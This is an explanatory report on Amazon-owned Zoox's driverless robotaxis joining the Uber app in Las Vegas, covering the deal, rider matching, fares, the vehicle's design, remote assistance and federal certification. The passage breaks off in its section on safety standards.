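# Zoox robotaxis on the Uber app in Las Vegas

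## Uber, Zoox and robotaxi service before the deal

On 11 March 2026, the ride-hailing company Uber and Zoox, an Amazon-owned company that makes and operates driverless cars, announced a multiyear agreement to offer rides in Zoox's cars through the Uber app. The service opened in Las Vegas on 16 November 2026 and is due in Los Angeles by mid-2027. Zoox designed its car without a steering wheel, pedals or a driver's seat. Before the agreement, riders could book it only through Zoox's own app. When it announced the agreement, Zoox had run a public service in Las Vegas for six months and a smaller one in San Francisco for just under four months, without charging fares in either city.

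### Robotaxis, driver assistance and service areas

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying or invited passengers with no human driver. An automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, does all the driving within set conditions. Many ordinary new cars can also steer and brake for themselves on a stretch of highway, but the human driver remains responsible for the driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, classifies the technology by who is responsible.

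At the lower levels of NHTSA's automation scale, a car may sound a warning, brake in an emergency, or handle steering and speed together, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. NHTSA labels all of these levels "You Drive, You Monitor". At the next level, the system drives and a person must be ready to take over on request. At the top two levels, the occupants are only passengers. The first of these covers systems that work only in "limited service areas", including today's robotaxis, and the second covers systems that would work on every road in all conditions.

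An ADS can do all the driving in a car that still has a steering wheel, and most of Zoox's rivals fit their systems to ordinary passenger cars (Transport Topics, 2026). Companies also use the word "robotaxi" more loosely than the definition allows. For example, *Amazon-owned Zoox launches free, limited public service in Las Vegas* (Mathews, 2025) reported that Tesla's service in Austin had safety drivers in the front passenger seat at the time.

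A service area is the set of mapped streets and stops within which a robotaxi may carry riders. The operator sets the area and extends it as mapping and testing proceed, so it usually covers only part of a city. Uber complained in its *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026), a statement to investors, that operators around San Francisco did not serve, or had not even mapped, less affluent places such as Oakland. The complaint serves Uber's interests, since it can offer human drivers in those places. Weather can also limit service. During the winter storms of late January 2026, Uber took driverless cars off its network in Austin, Atlanta and Dallas at the request of the companies that supplied them.

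### Zoox

Tim Kentley-Klay and Jesse Levinson founded Zoox in 2014 to design a vehicle for driverless ride-hailing from the ground up and write its driving software. Amazon agreed in June 2020 to buy the company. It said at the time that Zoox would remain a standalone business under Aicha Evans, the chief executive, and Levinson, the chief technology officer.

Amazon did not publish the price it paid for Zoox. Demaitre, writing for a robotics trade site that summer, could cite only reports of about $1.2 billion, and AP News' *Amazon's Zoox launches its robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2025) and Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026) both give that figure. It is better sourced than the $1.3 billion given elsewhere, for instance in SentiSense's *Zoox Robotaxis Partner with Uber for Vegas and LA Launch*, a summary on a stock-news site.

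Zoox co-founder Jesse Levinson ruled out parcel delivery for now. *Amazon robotaxi service Zoox to start charging for rides in 2026* (Gerut, 2025) reported his "laser focus" on moving people. Levinson told Axios that Amazon would not have bought Zoox without the vehicle, and that ride-hailing was a new market for Amazon's customers.

Zoox does nearly everything itself. It designs the car, builds it in a former bus factory in Hayward, California, runs the depots, takes bookings and sends out the cars. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the US market, buys cars from Jaguar, Geely and Hyundai, adds its own driving system, and lets partners run some of its depots. Axios judged that Zoox's approach could eventually bring in more profit but "multiplies the number of things Zoox has to get right". Zoox hopes to build 10,000 robotaxis a year, but by August 2026 it had built a little more than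 100 in all. Levinson expected the company to spend "double-digit billions" on growth.

Zoox has tested its technology in San Francisco since 2017, as Evans told The Robot Report, and in Las Vegas since 2019. The early Las Vegas cars were Toyota Highlanders with Zoox's sensors and a safety driver. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Zoox launches its Las Vegas robotaxi service* (2025), Zoox put its own four-seat vehicle on the city's roads in June 2023, a little over two years before opening rides to the public.

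### Uber

Uber runs a marketplace. Its app assigns each ride request to a car, a step known as matching, and for most of the company's history all of those cars had drivers. Uber is far larger than any robotaxi service. At the end of 2025, it reported more than 40 million trips a day, including deliveries, and 202 million monthly users. It estimated that driverless cars, on its own app and elsewhere, made 0.1% of the world's ride-hailing trips.

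Uber's Advanced Technologies Group worked on a self-driving system for about five years, until December 2020, when Uber sold the group to Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks and cars. Crowe (2020), in *Uber sells self-driving unit to Aurora, ending a tumultuous era*, reported the sale as the end of Uber's in-house effort. Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora, and Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, joined Aurora's board, according to Aurora's announcement. The Irish Times' *Uber sells self-driving car division to Aurora Innovation* put the resulting stake at 26%. Amazon, also a backer of Aurora, had agreed to buy Zoox less than six months before the sale.

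Since then Uber has listed other companies' vehicles. By early 2026 hundreds of driverless cars were carrying Uber riders in Austin and Atlanta, and the company expected to offer driverless trips in as many as 15 cities worldwide by the end of the year. PhocusWire named Waabi of Canada and the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide among Uber's partners, and said that a car from Nuro and Lucid was due for road tests. In Las Vegas, another developer, Motional, opened to Uber riders on 13 March 2026, two days after the Zoox announcement. Its chief executive, Major (2026), called this a "supervised service phase" in *Motional Robotaxis Now Available on Uber in Las Vegas*. Uber would rather not own the cars in the long run, but it has told investors that it may buy some in the first years to speed things up.

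Uber argues for this arrangement on the grounds that demand for rides is uneven. By its figures, demand in Austin on a typical Monday is about 45% of a Saturday's, and demand in the quietest hours of a day falls to about 5% of the week's peak. An operator with a fixed fleet and its own app must either buy enough cars for Saturday night and leave most of them parked on Monday, or buy fewer and turn riders away on Saturday. On a network that also has human drivers, the robotaxis can stay busy all week while the drivers cover the peaks. Uber chose these figures for investors who had asked whether robotaxis would hurt it, but the arithmetic is sound and applies with some force to Las Vegas, which depends on conventions, fights and weekend visitors.

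### Free rides in Las Vegas

Zoox opened its Las Vegas service to the public on 10 September 2025, after offering rides first to employees and then to their friends and families. Anyone with the Zoox app could request a ride, but only between five places: the Resorts World, Luxor and New York-New York hotels, a Topgolf driving range, and AREA15, an entertainment complex. The longest trip was about three miles, according to AP News. About 50 vehicles served Las Vegas and San Francisco, most of them in Nevada. Waymo was then operating in five cities and had driven 100 million miles, according to Mathews.

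A reporter tried the service soon after the launch and described the ride in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Zoox Las Vegas robotaxi*. The rider chose a stop in the app, followed the car on a map, and checked its licence plate against the one on the screen. If another car came free nearby, the system could send that one instead. The rider then pressed a button to open the doors, fastened a seat belt and pressed "start ride". Staff at kiosks in Resorts World and AREA15 were available to help. A visitor who used the service in November 2025 reported in Classmethod's *I rode a fully autonomous taxi in Las Vegas* that Zoox wanted a payment card on file even though the ride was free.

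The route between two stops could vary. One car took the reporter down the Strip to Topgolf, and the car back took side streets and cut through the Luxor's parking lot. GeekWire noted that the vehicles did not yet drive on freeways. According to heise online's *Driving autonomously without a steering wheel with Zoox in Las Vegas*, the app accepted bookings only from people within walking distance of a stop, and individual stops became available and unavailable during the day for no evident reason. nextpit's reviewer could not decide what to call the service, since it did not go wherever the passenger liked, as a taxi does, or keep to a timetable, as a tram does.

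Reviewers mostly liked the ride and had only minor complaints about the driving. A commentary in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the car failed to detect some speed bumps with faded paint on a casino's access road. When Lee (2026) rode for Business Insider in January, the car abandoned a lane change in heavy traffic on the Strip, stopping at an angle between two lanes for about ten seconds.

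Riders often waited a long time for a car. The Review-Journal's reporter waited about 15 minutes on average over four rides, and nextpit's reviewer waited close to 45 minutes. The Classmethod visitor, on a Sunday evening, got a first estimate of 44 minutes, which kept changing. Lee requested a car at the Luxor on a Thursday night, got an estimate of 25 minutes and waited 37. The trip to AREA15 took nearly 35 minutes more. If three miles was still the longest trip on offer, the car averaged no more than about five miles an hour. A couple at AREA15 were trying to get a Zoox back to their hotel in the cold, but both they and Lee eventually called an Uber.

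These reports cover only a few writers' rides, and Lee's took place during the Consumer Electronics Show, when the city is full, so they don't establish an average wait. But fewer than 50 cars for the whole resort corridor would cause waits like these on any busy night, and Zoox evidently knew it had a problem. In a press release of 24 March 2026, which CleanTechnica's *Zoox Hits Big Milestone* (2026) reproduces, the company promised shorter waits, more accurate arrival times, and an estimate for riders before they booked.

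Zoox announced in the same release that it had more than doubled its stops in Las Vegas, adding the convention centre and most of the big hotels on the Strip. Limited service to events at the Sphere and T-Mobile Arena was to start with employees and open to the public later in the spring. Zoox also reported totals of more than 350,000 riders and nearly two million miles for the two cities. That is roughly 1,800 riders a day over the six and a half months since the launch. Zoox counted riders rather than trips, so a full car may have added four to the total. The company said it was beginning to see people use the service as practical transport, whereas Lee had thought two months earlier that it was something to try once.

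### San Francisco

The San Francisco service, which opened on 18 November 2025, worked differently. Zoox admitted riders from a waiting list based on their location and as it added cars to the fleet, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Launches Robotaxi Rides in San Francisco* (2025). It called them Zoox Explorers and asked for feedback in return for free rides. The service area covered most of SoMa, the Mission and the Design District. Riders could enter a street address or drop a pin on the map within that area, according to ABC7 News' *Zoox autonomous taxis welcoming first riders in San Francisco* (2025).

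In Las Vegas, anyone could ride with Zoox, but only to a short list of places. Its San Francisco service was much closer to an ordinary taxi, but was open only to the few people Zoox had invited. In March 2026, Zoox said it would quadruple its San Francisco service area that spring to cover much of the eastern half of the city, including Chinatown, North Beach and the Marina. It would still take riders from its waiting list, which more than 500,000 people had joined by then.

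### Why the rides were free

Zoox did not charge for rides because its federal permission to operate a car without driver controls covered demonstrations but not paid service. AP News described the free months as a way to promote the service, and they may have helped do that, with Amazon able to bear the cost. But Zoox had wanted to start a paid service by the end of 2025. It dropped that date at the September launch, and a spokesperson told Mathews that paid rides would come "upon receiving regulatory approval". In December the company was talking about 2026. Federal regulators were still taking public comments on its request for approval when Zoox announced its expansion in March, and it did not start charging until August.

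### Riders from another company's app

Zoox had set out to run its own ride-hailing service in competition with Uber. At the Las Vegas launch, its stated goal was a free-flowing service like those of Uber and Lyft, and Levinson told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that he expected its prices to be competitive with other ride-hailing options. Under that plan, Zoox would have to find all its passengers itself.

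The March 2026 agreement was Zoox's first venture with another company's ride-hailing service, according to Reuters' *Zoox and Uber tie up to deploy robotaxis on ride-hailing network* (2026). Once the service began, Uber users in Las Vegas could expect to get a Zoox car on some trips. In the joint press release, which Barchart carried, Zoox committed to keep taking bookings through its own app in both Las Vegas and Los Angeles.

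## The March 2026 agreement and the service that opened in November

### What the companies announced

In a joint press release on 11 March 2026, Uber and Zoox committed to adding Zoox's cars to the Uber app in Las Vegas that summer and in Los Angeles by mid-2027. Uber riders might then get a Zoox on "eligible trips", which the companies did not define. They called the arrangement a strategic partnership but did not say how long it would last. Bloomberg News' *Uber Partners With Zoox to Offer Robotaxi Rides* described it as a multiyear agreement.

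Bloomberg News noted that the two companies did not disclose how they would divide the revenue or whether Uber customers would pay for Zoox rides. When the companies promised a summer launch, Zoox was still waiting for federal permission to charge for rides.

The companies also did not disclose in the release how many cars Zoox would supply or whether either company could make similar deals with others. Zoox was keeping its own app in both cities, so its cars would serve both Uber and Zoox riders. The companies did not explain who would get the car if an Uber rider and a Zoox rider requested it at the same moment, which could matter a lot to riders because the fleet is so small.

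### From March to December

Zoox kept giving free rides through the spring and early summer. By early August, it had carried nearly a million riders in Las Vegas, San Francisco, Austin and Miami, according to Axios, up from the 350,000 it had reported in late March for the first two cities. It averaged a little under 5,000 riders a day between the two reports, more than twice the earlier rate, though the August figure includes two more cities.

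Zoox received federal permission for commercial service on 30 July and began charging fares in Las Vegas on 10 August. It did not say when it would charge in other cities, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026).

At the beginning of September, Zoox began serving its first airport, Harry Reid International, near the southern end of the Strip. Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026) reported on 3 September that travellers could book rides between the airport and the Strip. Zoox's longest Las Vegas trip had previously been about three miles, between entertainment venues. The airport service gave it a first chance to offer a trip that nearly every visitor who flies in has to make.

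Zoox robotaxis became available on the Uber app on 16 November, eight months after the announcement and almost eight weeks after summer ended. Technopolis News' *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas* (2026) and the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Uber запустил поездки на роботакси Amazon без руля и педалей* (2026) both covered the launch, but neither gave a reason for the delay. Zoox could not charge for rides until the end of July because it lacked federal permission, but it then took fares through its own app for 14 weeks before Uber riders got access to its cars.

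In Los Angeles, Zoox planned to start rides for employees and their families and friends before the end of 2026, and to open a commercial service in 2027. Technopolis News and Kommersant gave the date for Uber riders there as 2027, while the March release said "mid-2027". The less specific date may be shorthand, or it may allow for a later start.

On Uber's third-quarter earnings call, shortly before the launch, chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi called Las Vegas the first US city where Uber riders could reach two fully driverless partners. This was slightly premature. The other partner, Motional, still had a safety driver in its cars when Zoox joined the app, but had begun carrying Uber riders without one by 2 December, as Broderick (2026) reported in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*.

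### Requesting a ride on Uber

Uber riders cannot order a Zoox. They enter a destination as usual and choose a type of ride, and the app may assign them a Zoox if they have picked one of five:

- UberX, the standard service
- Comfort, which offers newer and roomier cars
- Electric
- Comfort Electric
- Wait & Save, which costs less for people willing to wait longer

UberXL, the option for larger groups, is not among them, and a Zoox has only four seats.

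Uber charges nothing extra for a Zoox ride. Riders can turn on autonomous rides in the app's ride preferences. This improves their odds of getting a Zoox, according to Technopolis News, but does not guarantee one, according to Kommersant. Riders who have never opened that setting may also get one.

Neither company has given a figure for those odds, but they are probably low. AiSeek's *Uber adds Zoox robotaxis to Las Vegas platform* (2026), a machine-written digest of launch coverage, found no count of the Zoox cars in the city. Khosrowshahi told investors that the driverless fleets there would be limited at first and would grow over the following months. By August, Zoox had built only a little more than 100 robotaxis, which it was running in four cities. A Nevada permit allows up to 1,000 robotaxis in the Las Vegas area under Uber's partnerships with Zoox and Motional, far more than Zoox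 had built by then.

Khosrowshahi said on the same call that Uber would add a dedicated autonomous option "as availability and reliability improve". With so few cars, automatic matching is less risky for Uber. If riders could pick a robotaxi from the menu, many would face a long wait or find none available. Under automatic matching, they get a car with a driver instead, and most will never know they could have been matched with a Zoox.

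Automatic matching will also give some riders a driverless car they didn't ask for, so they need a way to refuse it. Uber (2026) published instructions in March for riders matched with a Motional car. The app shows riders that the car is autonomous, and they can accept it or switch to a human driver. Riders who accept unlock the car with the app when it arrives and can reach a human support agent during the trip. Motional (2026) described the same steps and added that its car gives passengers audio cues.

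Uber wrote those instructions for a converted Hyundai with ordinary doors. It very likely handles a refusal the same way for a Zoox, since the notice and the switch to another car happen in Uber's app before any vehicle arrives. Boarding may differ, because riders in Zoox's own service pressed one button to open the doors and another to start the ride. The launch coverage does not describe how Uber customers do either.

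### Booking through Zoox instead

Riders who want to be sure of getting a Zoox have to use the Zoox app, and will often pay more. Zoox set its fares at about the level of other companies' "comfort" tier, which Reuters put at 20% to 40% above a standard ride. On Uber, riders pay the price of the ride type they requested. If an UberX trip costs $15, the same trip at a comfort-tier price would cost $18 to $21, so an UberX customer who happens to get a Zoox would save $3 to $6. A Wait & Save customer would save more.

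This comparison rests on typical price differences, and nobody has published fares from the two apps for the same trip at the same time. Uber also raises its prices when demand is high, so the Zoox app could be cheaper on the night of a big fight. On an ordinary day, though, Zoox charges its own customers more than some Uber customers pay for a ride in the same vehicles. This is odd for a company that wants people to use its app, although riders who book through it are certain to get a Zoox, which Uber doesn't guarantee.

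Zoox calculates its fare from a base charge plus time and distance on the best route. Its cars do not always take the same route between two stops, but the rider does not pay extra if the car takes a longer one. Zoox shows any fee tied to a destination, such as an airport charge, before the trip.

The Uber and Zoox apps may not serve the same areas. Uber riders can get a Zoox in parts of Las Vegas that include the Strip, downtown and the Arts District, according to Kommersant. The last two are north of the Strip, so the cars now go well beyond the handful of resorts and attractions where Zoox began. Neither Kommersant nor Technopolis News mentioned Uber service at the airport. Kommersant's list was not meant to be complete, so the airport may be included, but a traveller who lands at Harry Reid and wants a Zoox can count only on Zoox's own app.

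When Zoox cars are scarce, riders using the Zoox app wait longer, and during the free months some gave up and called an Uber. The Uber app usually sends a non-Zoox car instead, before the rider notices a delay. Uber has not said how much longer, if at all, its app will make riders who have turned on the autonomous preference wait for a Zoox.

Zoox's own app also has a feature called Find My Zoox, which, according to Axios, lets riders choose a pattern of lights and sounds to identify their car in a crowded pickup zone. Zoox robotaxis look much alike, and several may be waiting outside a casino at once. The launch coverage does not mention an equivalent for Uber riders.

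### Pickup points at MGM's resorts

Pickup is difficult in Las Vegas because the big casino resorts have several entrances each, and their ride-hailing zones may be in a garage or at the end of a long service road. A human driver who cannot find a passenger can call, wave or ask a doorman, but a robotaxi needs a place where it is allowed to stop and where the passenger knows to go.

Uber and Zoox announced a separate multiyear agreement with MGM Resorts International, which runs many of the largest hotels on the Strip. It makes them the rideshare and robotaxi partners for MGM's Las Vegas properties, according to Technopolis News. They are to work on pickup and drop-off points and on signs that direct guests to the cars. Two of Zoox's five original stops, the Luxor and New York-New York, are MGM hotels, so part of the work extends arrangements that Zoox already had.

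The launch coverage doesn't include the number of pickup points, dates or payments for the MGM agreement, or whether the title of partner is exclusive. The agreement may only bring better signs, which would be a convenience for guests. But if it gives Uber and Zoox the best kerb space at MGM's hotels and keeps rivals further from the door, it could be worth more to them than a lot of advertising, because tired visitors tend to take the nearest car.

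### Who does what

*Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber* (Singh, 2026) describes Khosrowshahi's general aim as leaving the cars to rival developers while Uber keeps the customer, takes the bookings, assigns the cars and collects the fares. In Las Vegas, Uber does little more than this. It told reporters that it would not handle maintenance or other services for Zoox there, and Technopolis News contrasted this with Uber's arrangements with other developers.

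Zoox already ran depots in Las Vegas for customers of its own app, and Uber trips use the same cars, so Uber has to rely on Zoox to deal with a robotaxi that is dirty, has broken down or has stopped in the middle of the Strip. Uber itself can answer a customer's complaint, refund the fare or send another car.

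## The Zoox vehicle and how it is operated

An Uber rider matched with a Zoox gets a four-seat electric car with two benches that face each other. It has doors on both sides and no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It is just under 12 feet long, shorter than most small hatchbacks, but about as tall as a large SUV. The two ends look identical, and the car can drive with either one in front. These details come from Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), a manual for police and fire crews.

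### What the features are for

Levinson told Rogelberg (2025) that seats facing each other suit groups better than the two rows in a Waymo. But half the seats face backwards, which makes some people queasy. Choosing the forward-facing bench may not help for long, because it faces backwards once the car reverses direction.

Because the seats face each other, there is also no dashboard to hold ordinary front airbags, so Zoox developed a horseshoe-shaped airbag. When Zoox unveiled the car in 2020, Axios' *Zoox unveils a modern stagecoach for the driverless era* described airbags that wrap around the passengers and keep them apart in a crash. The type of collision and where people are sitting determine which airbags inflate.

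The car has a motor at each end and four-wheel steering, so it can leave a dead end or a crowded hotel driveway without turning round. But other road users can't tell from its shape which way it is about to go, so it needs lights and reflectors to indicate its direction. On the latest version, the reflectors change position and colour when the car switches direction, according to *Zoox unveils production-ready robotaxi for U.S. expansion* (Oitzman, 2026).

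The doors slide sideways. Zoox (2022) told NHTSA in a letter that sliding doors take up less space than hinged ones and are less likely to hit objects or other road users. The doors normally run on electric power, which lasts about five minutes after a crash. After that, someone has to hold up an emergency handle and drag the door open, and rescuers outside must break a window to reach the handle.

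### Weight, luggage, wheelchairs and repairs

Zoox builds the car around two drive modules, one at each end. Each has its own motor, 400-volt battery and air-conditioning compressor. In 2020, Axios gave the total battery capacity as 133 kilowatt-hours, enough for 16 hours between charges. All this equipment brings the car's weight to 2,650 kg, several hundred kilograms more than a Toyota Highlander, which is over three feet longer.

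Zoox's *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) gave the car's maximum loaded weight as 3,000 kg, which leaves 350 kg for people and bags after the car's own weight. Four riders averaging 80 kg would use 320 kg, leaving 30 kg, or about one large suitcase. The batteries sit under the benches and the drive modules fill the ends, so luggage probably has to travel in the cabin. Two people with suitcases should fit, but four people going to the airport may not.

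Passengers who stay in their wheelchairs need a ramp or lift and a way to secure the chair. The list of vehicle features that Zoox provides for emergency crews includes neither, and Uber's wheelchair-accessible option is not among the five ride types that can bring a Zoox. Someone who can move to a bench and fold the chair could probably ride, but the chair would take up floor space.

A Zoox vehicle is likely to be harder to repair than a converted car. Zoox maintains the fleet itself, and a Toyota or Hyundai dealer would not stock its doors or sensor pods. Because its two ends are identical, the vehicle may need fewer kinds of spare parts, but it has two of many components to maintain. Towing it with its wheels on the ground causes serious damage and may overheat the high-voltage system, so Zoox prefers a flatbed truck. Police may push a stranded car with their vehicles' bumpers if no Zoox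 crew is available, but they risk breaking its sensors.

### Sensors

Zoox uses several kinds of sensor because each has different weaknesses. Ordinary cameras detect signs and traffic lights, and long-wave infrared cameras pick up the heat of people and animals in the dark. Radar measures distance and speed and works well in rain and fog. Lidar measures the shape and position of objects by timing reflected laser pulses.

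The sensors sit in pods at the four corners of the car. TechSpot's *Zoox unveils its self-driving robotaxi* reported in 2020 that each corner had a 270-degree view. The car's body blocks the remaining quarter of the circle, a different quarter for each pod. Three of the four pods therefore cover any distant object, and if one of them fails, two still do. The overlap is smaller close to the car, where only the two pods on the near side cover a person standing by the doors.

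The Zoox vehicle has no windscreen wipers for a driver, but it has a system for clearing its sensors. It also relies on software to interpret correctly what the sensors detect. In July 2026, Zoox recalled its driving software because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke.

### How the software drives

Zoox (2026) divides the robotaxi's driving software into five functions: localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control. It does so in an account of its safety case, which is the company's argument that the vehicle is safe enough to deploy.

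1. Localisation works out exactly where the car is on its map.
2. Perception picks out the van and the pedestrian from the sensor data.
3. Prediction estimates where each is likely to be over the next few seconds.
4. Planning chooses a path and speed that keep clear of both and follow the rules of the road.
5. Control turns that plan into commands for the steering, motors and brakes.

The software repeats these steps continuously, so if the pedestrian stops or turns back, the plan changes.

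A separate collision checker examines the planned path and can intervene if it finds the path unsafe. It has its own perception software and algorithms, so it could detect a pedestrian the main system missed. The two may still share sensors, in which case dirt or smoke could affect both.

Outsiders can't examine much of this in detail. Zoox sent NHTSA nine appendices to support its request for exemption from parts of eight federal safety standards, and the public versions are redacted, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026).

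### Bad weather, faults and crashes

Zoox tries to keep its cars out of conditions they can't handle. In September 2025, its Las Vegas cars could drive by day or night, in moderate rain or light fog, on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph. Zoox ruled out heavy rain, snow, winds above 25 mph, flooded roads, and roads hidden by sand or gravel.

If a part fails during a trip, the car is supposed to keep going on its backups or bring itself to a safe stop, for instance by pulling over. It can do this without a connection to Zoox's staff. If one of its two batteries has a minor fault, the other powers the whole car with no loss of function. But if either has a safety-critical fault, the car shuts down the entire high-voltage system, including the supply to the motors, so it may not reach the kerb.

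When the car detects a collision, it stops, applies its brakes, turns on its hazard lights, unlocks the doors, alerts Zoox and leaves autonomous mode. In some crashes, including any in which an airbag inflates, it also disconnects the high-voltage batteries. The car may not detect a light scrape or contact with something small or soft.

### Teleguidance

Zoox calls its remote assistance "TeleGuidance" and the people who provide it "tacticians". In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked companies developing driverless vehicles how they used such workers. Zoox's general counsel, Christopher Nalevanko, replied in March that tacticians can see and hear what the driving system does, as well as see its planned next actions. They monitor the fleet and give guidance when a car requests it.

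A car might request help at a road closure that isn't on its map. The tactician can assess the scene, approve or suggest another route, or propose a path around the obstruction. The driving system then determines whether and how to follow the advice. Tacticians don't steer or brake, so Zoox argues that a connection delay is less dangerous than it would be in remote driving. If a tactician's view of the scene is out of date, the car should reject any advice that no longer fits the road. That protection depends on the car's perception, and the car may have requested help because it could not interpret the scene.

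Federal rules for the free rides allowed remote staff to do more than guide the cars. In its permission letter, NHTSA (2025) required a trained assistant to be on duty at all times, ready to make any car stop, stay stopped or pull over. NHTSA also allowed remote driving, which Zoox calls "Rovebot operation", but only for short jobs such as recovering or repositioning a car. Staff sent to a stranded vehicle had to be able to take control of it this way. The letter expired on 4 August 2026, after Zoox had received permission for commercial service.

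Nalevanko did not tell Markey how many tacticians Zoox employs or how often its cars send requests for help, although the senator had requested both figures. Without those figures, it is hard to know how much human work goes into each driverless trip. NHTSA should have a better idea, since its 2025 letter required monthly reports of every unplanned input from a remote assistant.

All of Zoox's tacticians work in the United States, at more than one centre, whereas Waymo also uses remote staff abroad. When Zoox's tacticians get too busy, the company can bring in more, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of cars available. A shortage of tacticians could therefore mean fewer cars for riders on both apps, even if the depot is full of cars.

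### Why no one on board can take over

The Zoox vehicle has no driving controls for passengers. They can open the doors from a touchscreen or pull the emergency handle, but neither they nor police and firefighters can steer the car around an obstruction or move it out of a live lane. Only Zoox's remote operators or trained crews at the scene can switch off autonomous mode, and according to the manual, emergency workers should call Zoox before touching the car. By contrast, someone could get behind the wheel of a robotaxi converted from a Hyundai or Jaguar.

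A startled passenger can't grab the controls, but everyone at the scene depends on Zoox answering the phone. NHTSA's 2025 letter required Zoox to report any car that was stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and needed outside help.

### Help and monitoring during a ride

Riders can talk to Zoox's remote staff over the car's audio system at any time, and people outside can do the same by pressing a button beside the doors. A remote operator can also play recorded messages through the outside speakers. One warns that the car is about to move, and another orders people to keep away and tells them they are being recorded.

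Zoox monitors the car for safety problems throughout the trip. Inside, it must at least detect which seats are occupied, because this helps determine which airbags inflate. Nalevanko told Markey that tacticians have no access to riders' personal information. He also said that Zoox encrypts the data sent between the cars and its centres, and logs every input from a tactician in case it needs to review them.

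A Zoox vehicle has no driver to look after a child or notice a phone left on the seat. During the free rides, Zoox did not carry children under eight, and older children had to travel with an adult. For the version it released in June 2026, Zoox chose seat and floor colours that make forgotten belongings easier for riders to spot before they leave.

### The Toyota test cars

Zoox still uses converted Toyota Highlanders, like its early Las Vegas cars, for testing. They keep their normal controls, and a safety operator can take over immediately, according to Zoox's guide for emergency workers (Zoox, 2025). Passengers who book through the Uber app ride in the purpose-built car.

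Zoox needs the Toyotas because it can't put a safety driver in a car without controls. Waymo drove millions of supervised miles before it removed its safety drivers. Zoox relied more heavily on simulation and analysis, as its vice president Qi Hommes explained in Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026).

Before releasing new driving software, Zoox runs it through simulations that search for the conditions most likely to cause a crash. It weights the results by how often its cars meet those conditions on real roads. It also replays recorded drives with the new software and stages difficult scenes on closed courses. Finally, Zoox tests the software in traffic in the Toyotas, with human drivers watching how it behaves.

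Zoox uses these tests and its estimates of mechanical faults and tactician errors to calculate how many miles it expects the robotaxis to travel per collision, injury and death. It clears the software only if the results meet its targets, which it sets to be "significantly safer" than human driving on similar roads. Zoox's article gives neither the targets nor the estimates, so readers can judge only the method. Hommes said that three million miles of real driving had given the company high confidence in its predictions. Axios cautioned that the method and its assumptions are Zoox's own and that publishing them is not independent certification.

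Zoox can use its Toyota Highlanders to test whether the software spots a cyclist or gives way properly, but they are longer and lighter than the robotaxi and lack its four-wheel steering. Zoox therefore has to test the robotaxi's braking and handling separately, on closed courses and by introducing faults into the robotaxi's systems.

### The fleet and the factory

The software recall in July 2026 covered 105 driverless robotaxis that had been on public roads since late April, according to NHTSA. This is the latest firm count of the fleet across all Zoox's cities, and it is roughly double the number in service at the Las Vegas launch ten months earlier.

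In June 2025, Zoox opened a 220,000-square-foot factory in Hayward, where it hopes to eventually build 10,000 robotaxis a year. It now uses its original Fremont plant for the Toyotas and sensor pods, according to *Zoox opens first US robotaxi serial production facility* (Awan, 2025).

When the Hayward factory opened, it was making one robotaxi a day on a line of 21 stations. The Altoona Mirror (2025) reported that Zoox hoped to reach three an hour in 2026. Over two eight-hour shifts, that would be 48 a day, or 10,000 in about 210 working days. The line can't have kept up even its opening pace, because one robotaxi every weekday would have produced more than 250 by July 2026, over twice the total Zoox had built by August.

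The slow start may have been deliberate. Zoox was still revising the car, had no permission to charge for rides, and introduced its production design only in the summer of 2026. In August, Oitzman reported that Zoox was moving production of that design to Hayward and promising 100 vehicles a week as its service grew. That rate is about 5,000 a year, which is half the factory's stated capacity but twice the 2,500 a year Zoox asked federal regulators to allow.

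Zoox would need output on that scale to supply even a few cities. Transport Topics' *Amazon Ramps Up Zoox Robotaxi Factory* reported plans for 500 to 1,000 cars in each small or medium-sized market and about 2,000 in each major city. All the cars on the road in July 2026 equaled about a fifth of a 500-car fleet.

Zoox expects each car to last about five years or 500,000 miles. To reach that mileage in five years, a car would have to drive about 270 miles a day, or 16 hours at an average of 17 mph. Between late March and mid-August 2026, Zoox's reported total mileage rose from nearly two million to three million. With about 100 cars running, that is around 70 miles per car per day.

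## The federal exemption for a car without driver controls

In the United States, the manufacturer certifies on a label that a car meets all of the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), the federal equipment and crash rules. No regulator has to confirm this before a new model goes on sale, but NHTSA can inspect the car later if it has doubts. A manufacturer whose car does not meet every standard needs an exemption. Zoox first certified its car as compliant, spent almost three years defending that decision, and then applied for exemptions.

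### Zoox certifies its own car

Zoox attached its certification label on 30 June 2022 and announced the certification in July. In November, it told NHTSA that it had classed the vehicle as a passenger car and worked out which passenger-car standards applied. It said it could use NHTSA's published test procedures as written for 20 of them and with minor adjustments for four more. For another three, it devised its own way of applying the controls and kept the rest of the procedure.

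Where a standard seemed to require equipment that only a human driver would use, Zoox interpreted the standard according to its safety purpose. NHTSA had sometimes done the same. In 1999 it allowed a hybrid car that could restart its own engine, although the literal wording of a 1968 standard prohibited this. In 2016 it decided that a rule about depressing the brake also allowed the car to apply the brake itself.

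These precedents helped Zoox only partly, because they concerned cars that did a familiar job in a new way, while Zoox wanted to omit some equipment. The wiper standard begins "Each vehicle shall have a power-driven windshield wiping system", which is hard to read as optional.

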